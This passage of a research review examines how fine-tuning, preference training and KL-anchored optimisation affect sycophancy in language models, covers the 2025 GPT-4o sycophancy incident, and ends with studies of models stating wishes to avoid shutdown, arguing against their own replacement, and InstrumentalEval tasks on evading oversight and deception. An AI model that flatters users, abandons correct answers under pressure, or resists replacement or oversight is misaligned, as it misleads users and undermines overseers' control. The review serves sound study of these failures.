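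Models learned to give up an answer in conversation at a different stage, during fine-tuning. After a model had answered, Yao and colleagues replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Base models largely kept their answers. Every fine-tuned checkpoint dropped correct answers more often than its base did, no matter how firmly the answers were held. When the objection named another option, most fine-tuned models gave up firmly held answers nearly as often as loosely held ones. A model that treated the objection as evidence should have been less swayed when it was surer of its answer, so Yao and colleagues describe this behavior as compliance with a disagreement.

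Yang and colleagues report what looks like the opposite. They used SycEval, in which a user disputes a model's answers to 500 mathematical and 500 medical questions, and measured how often the model changed a correct answer to a wrong one. Base models did so in 59 to 78 per cent of cases, compared with 51 to 61 per cent after SFT.

The two results measure different things. When a model's first answer was correct, every SycEval rebuttal named a wrong one, and three of the four versions added a claim to expertise, an invented explanation or a fabricated citation. Half of the rebuttals came before the model had answered. The test therefore largely measures how far models follow a claim, and Yao and colleagues found that base models do this too. Base models without a chat format received the conversation as plain text ending in "Revised Answer:", which encourages a revision.

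SycEval has no neutral reply for comparison either, and base models can change their answers even without pressure. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, wrote a verdict into the assistant's earlier turn and then had the user say they had been looking at the question again that evening. OLMo 3 7B, at the end of its first pretraining stage, reversed the verdict 46 per cent of the time. Some of the base-model answers that SycEval counts as sycophantic may be reversals of this kind.

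The drop in SycEval scores after SFT also came entirely from mathematics. In Tülu 3, the rate of abandoning correct answers fell from 55 to 28 per cent on mathematical questions but rose from 61 to 80 per cent on medical ones. SmolLM3 showed the same pattern, as did OLMo 3, except that OLMo 3's medical rate hardly changed. SFT may have made the models more confident in their mathematical answers without making them less responsive to users. After SFT, Tülu 3 also switched from wrong answers to right ones on medical questions 85 per cent of the time, so it yielded at nearly the same rate whether the user was right or wrong.

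### How much of the rise comes before preference training

Yang and colleagues wanted to know which stage makes models sycophantic, so they chose three models whose developers had released a checkpoint after every main stage. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 went through SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. SmolLM3 also had mid-training, a stage between pretraining and SFT that uses a smaller, more selective mix of data. For preference training, its developers used APO, a relative of DPO. The final version of SmolLM3 merges two earlier checkpoints.

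Besides SycEval, the researchers used the opinion questions from Anthropic and a test of social sycophancy called ELEPHANT. This contains requests for advice, statements that rest on assumptions, and posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. A judge model records whether each response validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's framing. The scores, in per cent, were:

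| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Social | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Social | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Social | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

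Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy. Their main result is that, across all three tests, the SFT checkpoints scored at least 92 per cent as high as the preference-trained ones. But this compares total scores, which include any sycophancy already in the base model. On the opinion questions, the OLMo 3 base model already scored 77 per cent as high as the final model, so a high ratio at SFT is weak evidence of how much each stage added.

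On the social test, at least 91 per cent of the rise from base to final model was in place after SFT in all three models. On the opinion questions, the stage at which the rise occurs varies by model. In Tülu 3, SFT accounts for 59 per cent of the rise and DPO for 34 per cent. In OLMo 3, SFT accounts for only 37 per cent, DPO for 10 per cent and RLVR for the other 53 per cent. SmolLM3 had already reached 96.1 per cent after mid-training, and SFT then lowered its score slightly.

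The claim therefore holds well for social sycophancy and for SmolLM3, holds less well for Tülu 3, and fails for OLMo 3 on opinions, where most of the rise came in the final stage, after both SFT and DPO. If the rewards in that stage depended only on checkable answers, the model was not directly rewarded for agreeing with people's politics, and agreement must have risen along with some other trait that was rewarded.

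Averages can also hide the effects of preference training. On Reddit posts whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, DPO raised OLMo 3's rate of validating the poster from 74 to 88 per cent and its rate of avoiding direct guidance from 66 to 84 per cent, but lowered its rate of accepting the poster's framing from 88 to 71 per cent. Human respondents validated the poster in about 7 per cent of cases. The social score in the table combines only the validation rate with three measures from other parts of the test, and rises by just 4 points.

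The base models' scores are less reliable than the rest. On the social test, only 15 to 48 per cent of their responses were coherent and relevant enough to count. In another part of the test, models only had to judge whether a poster was at fault. On posts that the forum had condemned, SmolLM3's base model sided with the poster 0.2 per cent of the time and OLMo 3's did so 99.7 per cent of the time. Yang and colleagues point out that each of these base models gave the same answer to almost every post, so neither figure measures sycophancy.

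All three pipelines used DPO or a related method for preference training, so the results don't show what RLHF with a separate reward model would have done instead. Optimising for approval at this stage can add to sycophancy.

### What the training text contributes

The base and SFT models' scores don't show which training text produced them. Huang and Cai tested 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages, including 504 from pretraining, on 240 short moral stories. In one, the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend who is deathly allergic to nuts. The researchers wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves, calling the action wrong in one version and acceptable in the other. The user then disagreed, and the model gave a second verdict.

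The main measure is the reversal rate after the user states the opposite opinion minus the rate after a neutral remark. In OLMo 3 7B, this difference jumped from 24 to 59 percentage points within the first 2,000 steps of mid-training, when instruction data entered the mix. It was still 54 points in the finished base model.

If the instruction data caused the jump, part of this base model's deference came from examples of an assistant serving a user, and less of it from people deferring to one another in ordinary writing. The developers' choice of examples would then explain the deference better than ordinary human writing would. The term "base model" would also be misleading if it implies that the model learned its habits only from such writing.

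Other lineages make the explanation less certain. K2-Horizon 3.7B already yielded at its first public checkpoint and showed no trend over the next 52 checkpoints. Apertus 8B also had instruction-style text in its pretraining mix, yet its difference stayed between 0.08 and 0.26 until SFT, which raised it from 0.10 to 0.27. The jump in OLMo 3 also appeared when the researchers labelled speakers in plain text, but they could not check it in the chat format because the early checkpoints did not understand the task well enough in that format. Huang and Cai caution that data, training objectives and other conditions change together between stages. To isolate the effect of one kind of text, researchers would have to change that text and retrain the model.

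The later stages had no uniform effect. Across 29 lineages, the median change between base and released model, whether up or down, was 0.11. Developers trained OLMo 3 7B along two main routes, one producing a model called Instruct and the other a reasoning model, Think. On moral stories, the Instruct route lowered the difference and the Think route raised it. But when Huang and Cai used factual claims, both routes raised it, from 0.39 in the base model to 0.50 in Instruct and 0.68 in Think. This makes it hard to name a single stage at which sycophancy appears, even for one model.

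Yao and colleagues report that Moskvoretskii and colleagues found a direction in OLMo 3's internal activations that corresponds to sycophancy. The direction appeared very early in pretraining, and the fine-tuned model inherited it. But a model can have such a direction and rarely use it, so its early appearance is consistent with almost any rate of sycophancy in the base model.

Yang and colleagues used a similar direction to search the training data. They computed it as the average difference in activations between answers that agreed with a user and answers that disagreed, then scored training examples by how far they moved the model along it. SFT and preference examples had about the same average score, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples. The four highest-scoring datasets in each pipeline were all SFT datasets.

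That supports their case only weakly. In OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, the top dataset consists of mathematical word problems. The typical examples are about a Mr Johnson weighing his cattle or taking his children to the pool, and contain no flattery. The direction seems to respond partly to named people and a cheerful tone, as the researchers noticed. When they steered OLMo 3 along it at their selected layer, a judge's rating of the model's sycophancy rose by less than one point out of 100, while the ratings for the other two models moved by 20 points or more.

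Counting examples may also understate the effect of preference training. DPO learns from the difference between preferred and rejected responses, and in all three pipelines the preferred responses scored higher on the sycophancy direction. A small but consistent difference can have more effect than many examples that merely contain sycophancy.

### Which questions a model yields on

A model and its base can have similar average scores and still yield to pressure on different questions. Huang and Cai recorded how strongly pressure moved each model on each of the 240 stories, then tested whether an earlier checkpoint's pattern predicted the released model's. They first removed whatever the checkpoint's answers without pressure could predict. A score of 0 means the earlier pattern adds nothing to the prediction, and 1 means it predicts the rest perfectly.

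The scores measure similarity to the released model. For OLMo 3 7B Instruct, the base model scored 0.09, the SFT checkpoint 0.53 and the DPO checkpoint 0.92. For Think, the scores were 0.04, 0.89 and 0.91. A score of 0.92 doesn't mean that the model yields 92 per cent of the time or has acquired 92 per cent of its final sycophancy.

Models from the same base can differ sharply in how much they yield to an opposing opinion. Hermes 3 and Meta's own Instruct model both start from Llama 3.1 8B. On the story about the peanuts, an opposing opinion raised the probability of a reversal from 12 to 94 per cent in Hermes 3, but only from 49 to 60 per cent in Instruct. Such differences matter when testing a model before release. Huang and Cai took the 20 per cent of stories on which Tülu 3 70B yielded most and tried to identify them using other models. A list from Tülu's own DPO checkpoint was 90 per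 cent correct, while a list from another model with the same base was 50 per cent correct. Random choice would give 20 per cent.

The pattern survived better when developers skipped SFT. Five RL-Zero versions of OLMo 3 7B went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The base model's pattern predicted theirs with scores ranging from 0.33 for a version trained to follow instructions to 0.94 for one trained on mathematics. This fits Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning stays closer to its starting point than SFT does. But the scores depended on the format, and ranged from 0.05 to 0.76 when the chat template replaced plain speaker labels.

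This is a more serious problem for the hope about human text than a change in the average. Across 29 lineages, the base model's pattern had a median score of only 0.03. Even when a released model yields about as much as its base, it mostly yields in different cases, so a stable average is poor evidence that fine-tuning has preserved what the base model learned.

### What an anchor to the SFT model preserves

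A KL penalty anchored to the SFT model helps preserve any sycophancy that SFT introduced. In Tülu 3, SFT raised agreement with users' opinions from 72 to 85 per cent. If this rate applies to every prompt and later rewards favour neither agreement nor disagreement, the optimum under the penalty stays at 85 per cent. Returning to 72 per cent would mean a KL divergence of only about 0.05 nats, but the optimum moves there only if disagreeing earns about 0.77β more reward than agreeing, where β is the penalty coefficient.

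Some changes during SFT are much larger. OLMo 3 validated posters who were in the wrong in about 20 per cent of the base model's few coherent responses, and in 74 per cent of responses after SFT. Reversing this would use about 0.64 nats of KL divergence and require a reward difference of about 2.5β, or about 0.12 units of reward at β = 0.05. A developer could therefore undo the change without much trouble by deliberately rewarding frankness, but the KL anchor alone will preserve it.

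This may also partly explain why preference training changed so little in the study by Yang and colleagues. DPO's reference model is normally the SFT model, so training starts at the anchor and the objective penalizes moving away from it. Small changes are therefore partly expected from the method, and they don't show that the preference data were harmless. The same data could have had a larger effect with a weaker anchor.

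Preference training may still be partly responsible for sycophancy that appears during SFT. Yang and colleagues note that frontier models, which had already been through preference training, generated a sizeable portion of the SFT data in these pipelines. SFT on their responses can copy whatever sycophancy they had. A KL anchor to the resulting model would then preserve habits that came from another developer's reward and are only distantly related to how people in the pretraining text respond to correction.

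## Why does optimising for approval raise sycophancy while the penalty is on?

Sycophancy rises under a KL penalty when the reference model's agreeing responses tend to earn more reward than its other responses. The penalty only limits how far the model moves from the reference model, so training still shifts it towards responses that earn more reward. Reward models fitted to human preferences favour agreement on a sizeable minority of prompts. Like the tests of training stages, this evidence is about agreement with users, not deference to oversight.

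### The covariance condition

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when optimising a fixed reward makes a behaviour more common. They use the same anchored objective as above, but their β is the inverse of the penalty weight, so a larger value means stronger optimisation. In the formulas below, β is still the penalty weight. Their "base policy" is the reference model, fine-tuned or not.

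Let g(x, y) be any bounded score for a response. For sycophancy, g is 1 if the response endorses a false belief that the user has stated or implied, and 0 otherwise. Their first theorem gives the change in the average of g on a prompt:

E_opt[g] − E_ref[g] = Cov_ref(g, exp(r/β)) / Z(x)

The covariance is over the reference model's responses to that prompt, and it is positive if responses with a high g tend to have a high exp(r/β). Z(x) is always positive, so the behaviour becomes more common exactly when the covariance is positive.

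The optimum multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β)/Z, where Z is the reference average of exp(r/β). The new average of g is therefore E_ref[g · exp(r/β)]/Z. Subtracting the old average, E_ref[g], leaves the covariance of g and exp(r/β) under the reference model, divided by Z.

Raising the KL penalty's weight, β, usually shrinks the policy's shift away from the reference model, but no finite β removes it. If agreement with the user covaries positively with exp(r/β) under the reference model, where r is the approval reward, the optimal policy is more sycophantic than the reference, even though the penalty is working as intended.

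For a yes-or-no behaviour, the theorem becomes

p_opt − p = p(1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z(x)

where p is the reference model's rate of agreement, m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over its agreeing responses, and m₀ is the same average over the rest. This is the earlier odds rule in another form: the odds of agreeing rise by a factor of m₁/m₀.

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the reference model agrees with the user half the time and about 0.01 when it agrees 1 per cent of the time. Shapira and colleagues conclude that optimising for approval barely changes agreement if the reference model is confident of its own answer whatever the user thinks. If m₁/m₀ is 1.5, for instance, an agreement rate of 50 per cent rises to 60 per cent, but a rate of 1 per cent rises only to about 1.5 per cent.

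I would hold that protection to be weaker than it sounds.

 

Under stronger optimisation, with m₁/m₀ at 20, the same 1 per cent rises to about 17 per cent. p is the rate at which the model agrees after hearing the user's view, so a model can be sure of an answer when asked neutrally and still have a high p, as Yao and colleagues' results on firmly held answers suggest.

### Weak and strong optimisation

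When β is large compared with the differences in reward, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, so the shift is roughly Cov_ref(g, r)/β. For a yes-or-no behaviour, this equals p(1 − p)/β times the gap between the average rewards for agreeing and not agreeing. Sycophancy on a prompt therefore rises under weak optimisation if agreeing responses receive higher rewards on average. Shapira and colleagues call this the mean-gap condition. If p is 30 per cent, the gap is 0.5 and β is 5, agreement rises by about 2 percentage points.

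Strong optimisation can instead reduce sycophancy, because the exponential gives so much weight to the highest rewards. In their counterexample, agreeing responses always earn 1, while corrections usually earn 0 and occasionally earn much more. Suppose one correction in ten earns 3 and the reference model agrees half the time. Corrections average only 0.3, well below the 1 earned by agreement, and at β = 2 agreement rises to 55 per cent. At β = 0.5 it falls to 15 per cent, because the few corrections that earn 3 now outweigh the agreeing responses.

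A lemma in the paper's appendix helps explain the reversal. Each small increase in optimisation strength changes agreement in proportion to the covariance between agreement and reward under the current model, rather than under the reference model. Once optimisation is strong, the model has dropped most of its poor corrections. The remaining corrections score higher than agreeing does, so further optimisation favours correcting the user.

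A behaviour can also become more common despite earning less reward on average, as resisting correction did in the earlier example. A developer who compares only average rewards can therefore predict whether a behaviour will become more or less common under weak optimisation, but not reliably at the β used in training.

Best-of-N follows a similar rule, but it depends only on how responses rank, not on how far apart their rewards are. The shift is N times the covariance between g and U^(N−1), where U is the share of reference responses that score no higher than the given response. In the example above, best-of-2 selects an agreeing response 70 per cent of the time, but best-of-64 does so only about 4 per cent of the time, because 64 responses almost always include one of the excellent corrections.

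### How the reward comes to favour agreement

Optimisation can amplify a preference for agreement only if the reward already favours agreement. An RLHF reward model may do so even when it works as intended, because it is trained to reproduce what labellers prefer. In RLVR, a reward that favoured wrong answers would mean that the checker was faulty.

Developers usually fit reward models with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the log-odds that labellers prefer one response to another equal the difference between the two rewards. Shapira and colleagues study mixed pairs, in which one response agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. Their mixed-pair bias statistic is the average log-odds that labellers prefer the agreeing response, with each response weighted by its probability under the reference model. If labellers' preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model and the data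 are unlimited, this statistic equals the mean reward gap.

Optimisation can greatly amplify a mild bias towards agreement. If labellers prefer the agreeing response 60 per cent of the time whenever only one response in a pair agrees with the user, the reward gap between the two is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. At β = 0.1, a model that initially agreed in 30 per cent of responses would agree in about 96 per cent at the optimum.

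Labellers can also prefer agreement in most comparisons and still produce a reward that favours correction. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses each have a 60 per cent chance of beating a correction, while the tenth is so bad that it has only a 1 per cent chance. Agreement wins about 54 per cent of comparisons overall, but its average log-odds of winning is about −0.09, because a near-certain loss lowers the average much more than a narrow win raises it.

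Real preferences may not fit the Bradley-Terry model. The paper proves that the learned gap is still positive if the bias statistic exceeds ε/(δ(1 − δ)), where ε is the reward model's average error on mixed pairs and all the preference probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. With an average error of 2 percentage points and δ = 0.1, the statistic has to exceed about 0.22. If the statistic is below the threshold for a given ε and δ, the gap can have the wrong sign. In the paper's example with four responses, the statistic is 0.32 but the learned gap is −0.07.

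The bias is towards whatever view the user expresses, so labellers can favour agreement with users on both sides of the same dispute. Balancing the prompts between the two sides would not remove this bias.

The main evidence that labellers have such a bias comes from an older paper, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's public helpfulness data on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and whether the response matched the user's views. They then fitted a regression on these features that correctly predicted which response people had preferred in 71.3 per cent of held-out pairs, about the same accuracy as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

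Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the features that best predicted which response people preferred, though it did not always rank first. People also tended to prefer truthful responses. No single feature changed the probability of preference by more than about 6 percentage points, so the bias towards agreement was modest. The regression estimates the effect of agreement with the other features held fixed, whereas in the mixed-pair statistic the agreeing response is also the false one.

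A second test by Sharma and colleagues comes closer to a mixed pair. They collected 266 misconceptions and compared responses that convincingly endorsed each one with responses that corrected it. The reward model used to train Claude 2 preferred the sycophantic response to a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. It usually preferred corrections that came with an explanation, but on the hardest misconceptions it still preferred the sycophantic response in 45 per cent of cases. Crowd-workers also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The sycophantic responses were the best of 4,096 samples, so they were unusually persuasive.

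It is less clear why labellers would favour agreement. They may like a supportive tone, or they may share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses, since that person is especially likely to hold the belief in question. The crowd-workers in the misconception test had not written the prompts and still sometimes chose the false answer, so using separate labellers would remove at most part of the bias.

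### Measuring the tilt

To measure how often rewards favour agreement in practice, Shapira and colleagues used questions from TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and other factual tests. In some prompts, the user suggested an answer ("I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure"). In others, the user challenged an answer the model had already given. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 responses with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to be accurate, then scored all 128 with public reward models with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

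Corrective responses had the higher average reward on most prompts, but agreeing responses had it on roughly 30 to 40 per cent. That share was similar across the reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

The exact share is uncertain. The two instructions may have produced different styles as well as different answers, and reward models may simply give higher scores to the more encouraging style. The researchers didn't control for length or sentiment. Some prompts also fit the definition of sycophancy poorly, such as one in which the user guesses that the model's favourite colour is blue. And because half the candidates were designed to agree with the user and half to correct them, the figure doesn't measure how often a model would agree without being instructed to.

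They next tested whether the tilt predicts the effect of optimisation. They split the prompts by the sign of the reward gap and ran best-of-N on an SFT version of Llama 3 8B, which had not written any of the scripted responses. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. This result was partly expected, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and selected the responses. But it shows that a gap measured on scripted responses carries over to another model's own responses.

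Over the full set of prompts, a PPO-trained model was more sycophantic than the SFT checkpoint it started from. This could happen even if rewards favour agreement on only a minority of prompts. If the SFT model seldom agreed, its agreement rate had more room to rise than to fall. Suppose it agrees 10 per cent of the time on every prompt, and training multiplies the odds of agreement by five on 35 per cent of prompts and divides them by five on the rest. Agreement then rises to about 36 per cent on the first group and falls to about 2 per cent on the second, for an overall rate of about 14 per cent. The comparison covers only one pair of models and doesn't vary the penalty weight, so it can't show how much a tighter anchor would have helped.

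The covariance condition also makes sense of mixed results that Sharma and colleagues had reported for Claude 2's reward model. They measured mimicry, in which a model repeats a user's mistake about who wrote a poem, and feedback sycophancy, in which it judges an argument more kindly if the user likes it. Both increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. Yet best-of-N with the same reward model, applied to a version of Claude 1.3, reduced mimicry. The covariance depends on the responses that the starting model gives, so one reward model can push two models in opposite directions. (The two procedures also used different prompts, which may explain some of the difference.)

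Sharma and colleagues found that best-of-N selected less sycophantic responses when they prefixed the reward model's input with a user's request for truthful answers. They also ran best-of-4,096 on the hardest misconceptions, sampling from a model instructed to be sycophantic. About 75 per cent of the selected responses were still sycophantic, compared with about 25 per cent when an ideal judge that always preferred the truth made the selection. The starting model could therefore have given many more truthful answers, but the reward model did not select them.

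### Penalising agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose a correction that leaves the rest of the reward alone. For each prompt that expresses a false belief, they consider every policy that agrees with the user no more often than the reference model does, and choose the one with the smallest KL divergence from the ordinary RLHF optimum. They prove that there is exactly one such policy, and that ordinary training with a modified reward has it as its optimum:

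r_new(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ(x) · A(x, y), with λ(x) = max(0, β · ln(m₁/m₀))

A is 1 if the response agrees with the user and 0 otherwise. Without the penalty, optimisation would multiply the odds of agreeing by m₁/m₀. The penalty cancels this factor. In the earlier example with a few excellent corrections, λ is about 0.40 at β = 2 and zero at β = 0.5, where optimisation already reduces agreement.

The relative probabilities among agreeing responses, and among the rest, stay as they were at the ordinary optimum, so the model can still learn to write more clearly, for instance. But where the penalty applies, the rate of agreement returns to the reference model's rate and no lower, so any sycophancy from SFT remains.

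Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would take a lot of computation and might not generalise to new prompts. The paper therefore also derives a single λ for all prompts, which keeps average agreement at the reference level but lets it rise on some prompts if it falls on others. It cites Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward.

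Nobody has yet shown that the minimal version works in a full training run, or that it preserves more of RLHF's benefits than a cruder penalty would. It also needs a reliable detector of agreement, which is difficult because users often imply a view through framing, and a neutral answer can be hard to tell from a soft endorsement. Training against an imperfect detector rewards responses that agree in ways it misses, so the reward is still flawed.

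The penalty for agreeing also has to apply only when the user is wrong. A developer who can't identify the prompts where this happens might penalise all agreement, which would teach the model to reject correct suggestions.

Later work gives some reason to worry about this even when the training examples are well chosen. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue that factual sycophancy is partly a general habit of revising answers in light of claims in the prompt. They presented false claims from various sources to four recent OpenAI and Anthropic models. Claims attributed to a credible outside source shifted the models' answers far more than the user's own belief did. Telling a model that only a private grader, not the user, would see its answer made little difference.

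Models that resisted users' suggestions also tended to resist those from credible sources. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21 per cent of suggestions from users and 27 per cent from credible sources, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78 and 98 per cent. Half of these suggestions were correct answers to questions the model had first got wrong. System prompts that discouraged sycophancy lowered both rates.

In two smaller open models, the researchers zeroed 1,000 weights that supported sycophancy. Performance on general tasks stayed close to normal, but the models also accepted fewer valid corrections from reliable sources. None of these interventions was an agreement penalty during training, and the researchers think targeted training might reduce sycophancy without making models reject valid corrections. Until someone shows that it does, a developer who penalises agreement should also test whether the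 model still accepts correction when it is wrong.

These results complicate the idea that models agree in order to win approval, but they don't conflict with the covariance theorem, which doesn't explain why the reference model agrees with people. If the model agrees because it treats their claims as evidence, and raters reward that agreement, optimisation still makes agreement more common.

### The GPT-4o update

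The best-documented case in a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

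OpenAI's update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's responses. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user ratings probably amplified the shift, because they can favour agreeable responses. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI published no experiment separating the changes' effects.

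The account fits the theory well. Under weak optimisation, the covariance between agreement and a weighted sum of rewards is the weighted sum of the separate covariances. For example, if agreement has a covariance of −0.02 with the primary signal and +0.05 with user ratings, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give a total of −0.013, and sycophancy falls. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give +0.008, and sycophancy rises under the same KL penalty. Thumbs ratings also come from the person who wrote the prompt, which should be the worst arrangement under the conjecture about labellers.

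The case shows that a change in reward can make a deployed model more sycophantic. OpenAI's KL settings for the update are not public, so it is unclear whether a KL penalty was opposing the change or, if so, how strongly.

Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations of behaviour mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. The A/B tests relied partly on thumbs ratings, so they were poorly suited to revealing a fault that came from optimising for the same ratings. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy and launched the update because the user data looked good. It later called this the wrong decision.

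By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that GPT-4o was not behaving as intended, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Simon Willison, a software developer who compared the system prompts, first suspected an instruction to match the user's "vibe". He later reported that OpenAI had confirmed that this instruction did not cause the problem and that the new prompt was only a temporary fix.

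OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch. A single average score might not be enough, because sycophancy can vary by topic. In figures Willison quotes from Anthropic in 2026, an automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9 per cent of conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality.

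## Does further training make models say they would avoid shutdown or seek power?

Further training can make models more or less inclined to say they would avoid shutdown or seek power. In 2022, the answers of Anthropic's models expressed a stronger wish to avoid shutdown after more RLHF. In a 2026 study of OLMo 3, responses that reasoned about evading oversight or gaining power became more common after DPO, then fell below their starting level by the end of RLVR. OLMo 3's developers used no KL penalty in RLVR, so the fall can't be due to one. All these tests score what a model writes, and the results depend heavily on the prompt's wording and the judge.

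### The 2022 result

Perez and colleagues, whose sycophancy test was described earlier, also asked their models about shutdown, resources and changes to their goals. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) reports that larger models and models with more RLHF expressed a greater desire to acquire resources and to avoid changes to their goals. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) summarises the same work slightly differently, linking goal preservation to model size and shutdown avoidance to the amount of RLHF.

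Some of this tendency existed before RLHF. In the original paper's chart, the 22- and 52-billion-parameter models gave the self-preserving answer about 60 per cent of the time at zero RLHF steps, while smaller models stayed close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. Human text includes stories about machines that don't want to be turned off as well as people who accept correction, and a large model may draw on either when answering as an AI.

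This is a problem for relying on an anchor to preserve human-like deference, because the anchor would preserve a leaning towards self-preservation just as well. It would also do little to stop that leaning from growing, since a rise from 60 to 90 per cent adds only about 0.23 nats of KL divergence and needs a reward difference of about 1.8β. The 2022 result compares amounts of RLHF, not penalty weights, so it doesn't show how much of the rise a tighter anchor would have prevented.

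### What a stated preference can show

These questions have the same two-answer format as the sycophancy test, and the score measures how strongly a model favours the answer that expresses a wish to avoid shutdown or gain resources. The method takes little compute and needs no judge, so researchers can repeat it at every checkpoint.

But the model can't act on its answer, and the answer has no consequences for it. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* cautions that a model's choice of KEEP, the self-preserving option in the paper's benchmark, doesn't demonstrate an objective, motive or intention to preserve itself. A low score is also hard to interpret. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* that RLHF can teach a model to deny that it wants to survive, so asking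 it directly may only reveal what it has learned to say.

They instead tested whether a model's recommendation changed with its role. They gave the model benchmark scores for two AI systems, an old one in use and a new one that scored up to 5 percentage points higher on average, and asked whether to upgrade. The model answered once as the old system and once as its replacement. Its self-preservation rate is the share of 1,000 scenarios in which it argued against the upgrade as the old system but for it as the replacement.

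Most of the 23 models that Migliarini and colleagues tested scored above 40 per cent. A model answering at random would score 25 per cent, but it would also make the opposite reversal equally often, and the tested models almost never made that reversal. The reversals were most common when the new system was less than 2 points better. Models often brought up switching costs that the prompt had not mentioned when playing the old system, then dismissed those costs when playing the new one.

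Much of the difference in score between two Qwen3-30B models may come from thinking before answering, rather than from the training itself. Qwen3-30B Instruct scored 76.6 per cent, while Qwen3-30B Thinking, which has the same base model and further reinforcement learning for reasoning, scored 33.2 per cent. Qwen3-8B uses the same weights whether reasoning is on or off, and it scored 41.6 per cent with reasoning on and 85.6 per cent with it off.

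It is also unclear how much the test measures a preference for survival. A model that favoured its own continuation would score 100 per cent, but so would one that argued for whichever side the prompt gave it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3.5 per cent, so capable models don't necessarily do either.

### InstrumentalEval

Instrumental convergence is the hypothesis that agents with very different goals tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on and controlling more resources. In 2025, He, Li and colleagues introduced the benchmark InstrumentalEval in a paper asking whether RL-based language models are more likely to pursue such means. Comparing finished models is a weak way to answer this, because models trained by different methods usually also differ in size, data and developer.

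The benchmark has 76 tasks in six groups: evading shutdown, hacking computer systems, running copies of the model, hiding unwanted behaviour, strategically appearing aligned, and deception. The model writes a free response to each task, and another model judges whether the response shows instrumental reasoning. In one task, the model is organising a climate conference and learns that influential sceptics may disrupt it. In another, the model manages a project that has fallen behind and must report to a boss who may replace it. Several groups are relevant to deference to oversight, but the overall score also counts deceiving or manipulating people who have no authority over the model.

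Some prompts come close to requesting the behaviour. The conference prompt, for example, asks for steps that people might not notice and asks whether the model would consider subtle approaches. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) raises a similar objection to scenarios in which a model can keep its goal only by acting harmfully, because these may elicit problem-solving more than self-preservation.

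Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, measured how much the wording matters by adding one of two short endings to every prompt. One told the model to put uninterrupted work on its objective first and preserve its ability to act. The other required transparency and compliance with overrides. For the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, the share of responses that the judge counted as instrumental was:

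| Version | Ending that favours uninterrupted work | Ending that requires compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 60.0% | 25.4% |
| Instruct | 81.7% | 2.8% |
| Thinking | 73.2% | 4.2% |

The fine-tuned models look more power-seeking than their base model with the first ending and much less power-seeking with the second. Fine-tuning seems mainly to have made the models follow the prompt more closely. That helps an overseer who prompts the model to accept overrides, but it equally helps someone who prompts it to resist interruption.

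There was no neutral ending for comparison, and the base model figures leave out responses that made no sense. Hoscilowicz also advises against reading anything into differences of a few points on such a small benchmark. The differences between the endings are too large for that caution to apply, and they are larger than any change between training stages in the OLMo 3 study.

### OLMo 3 from one checkpoint to the next

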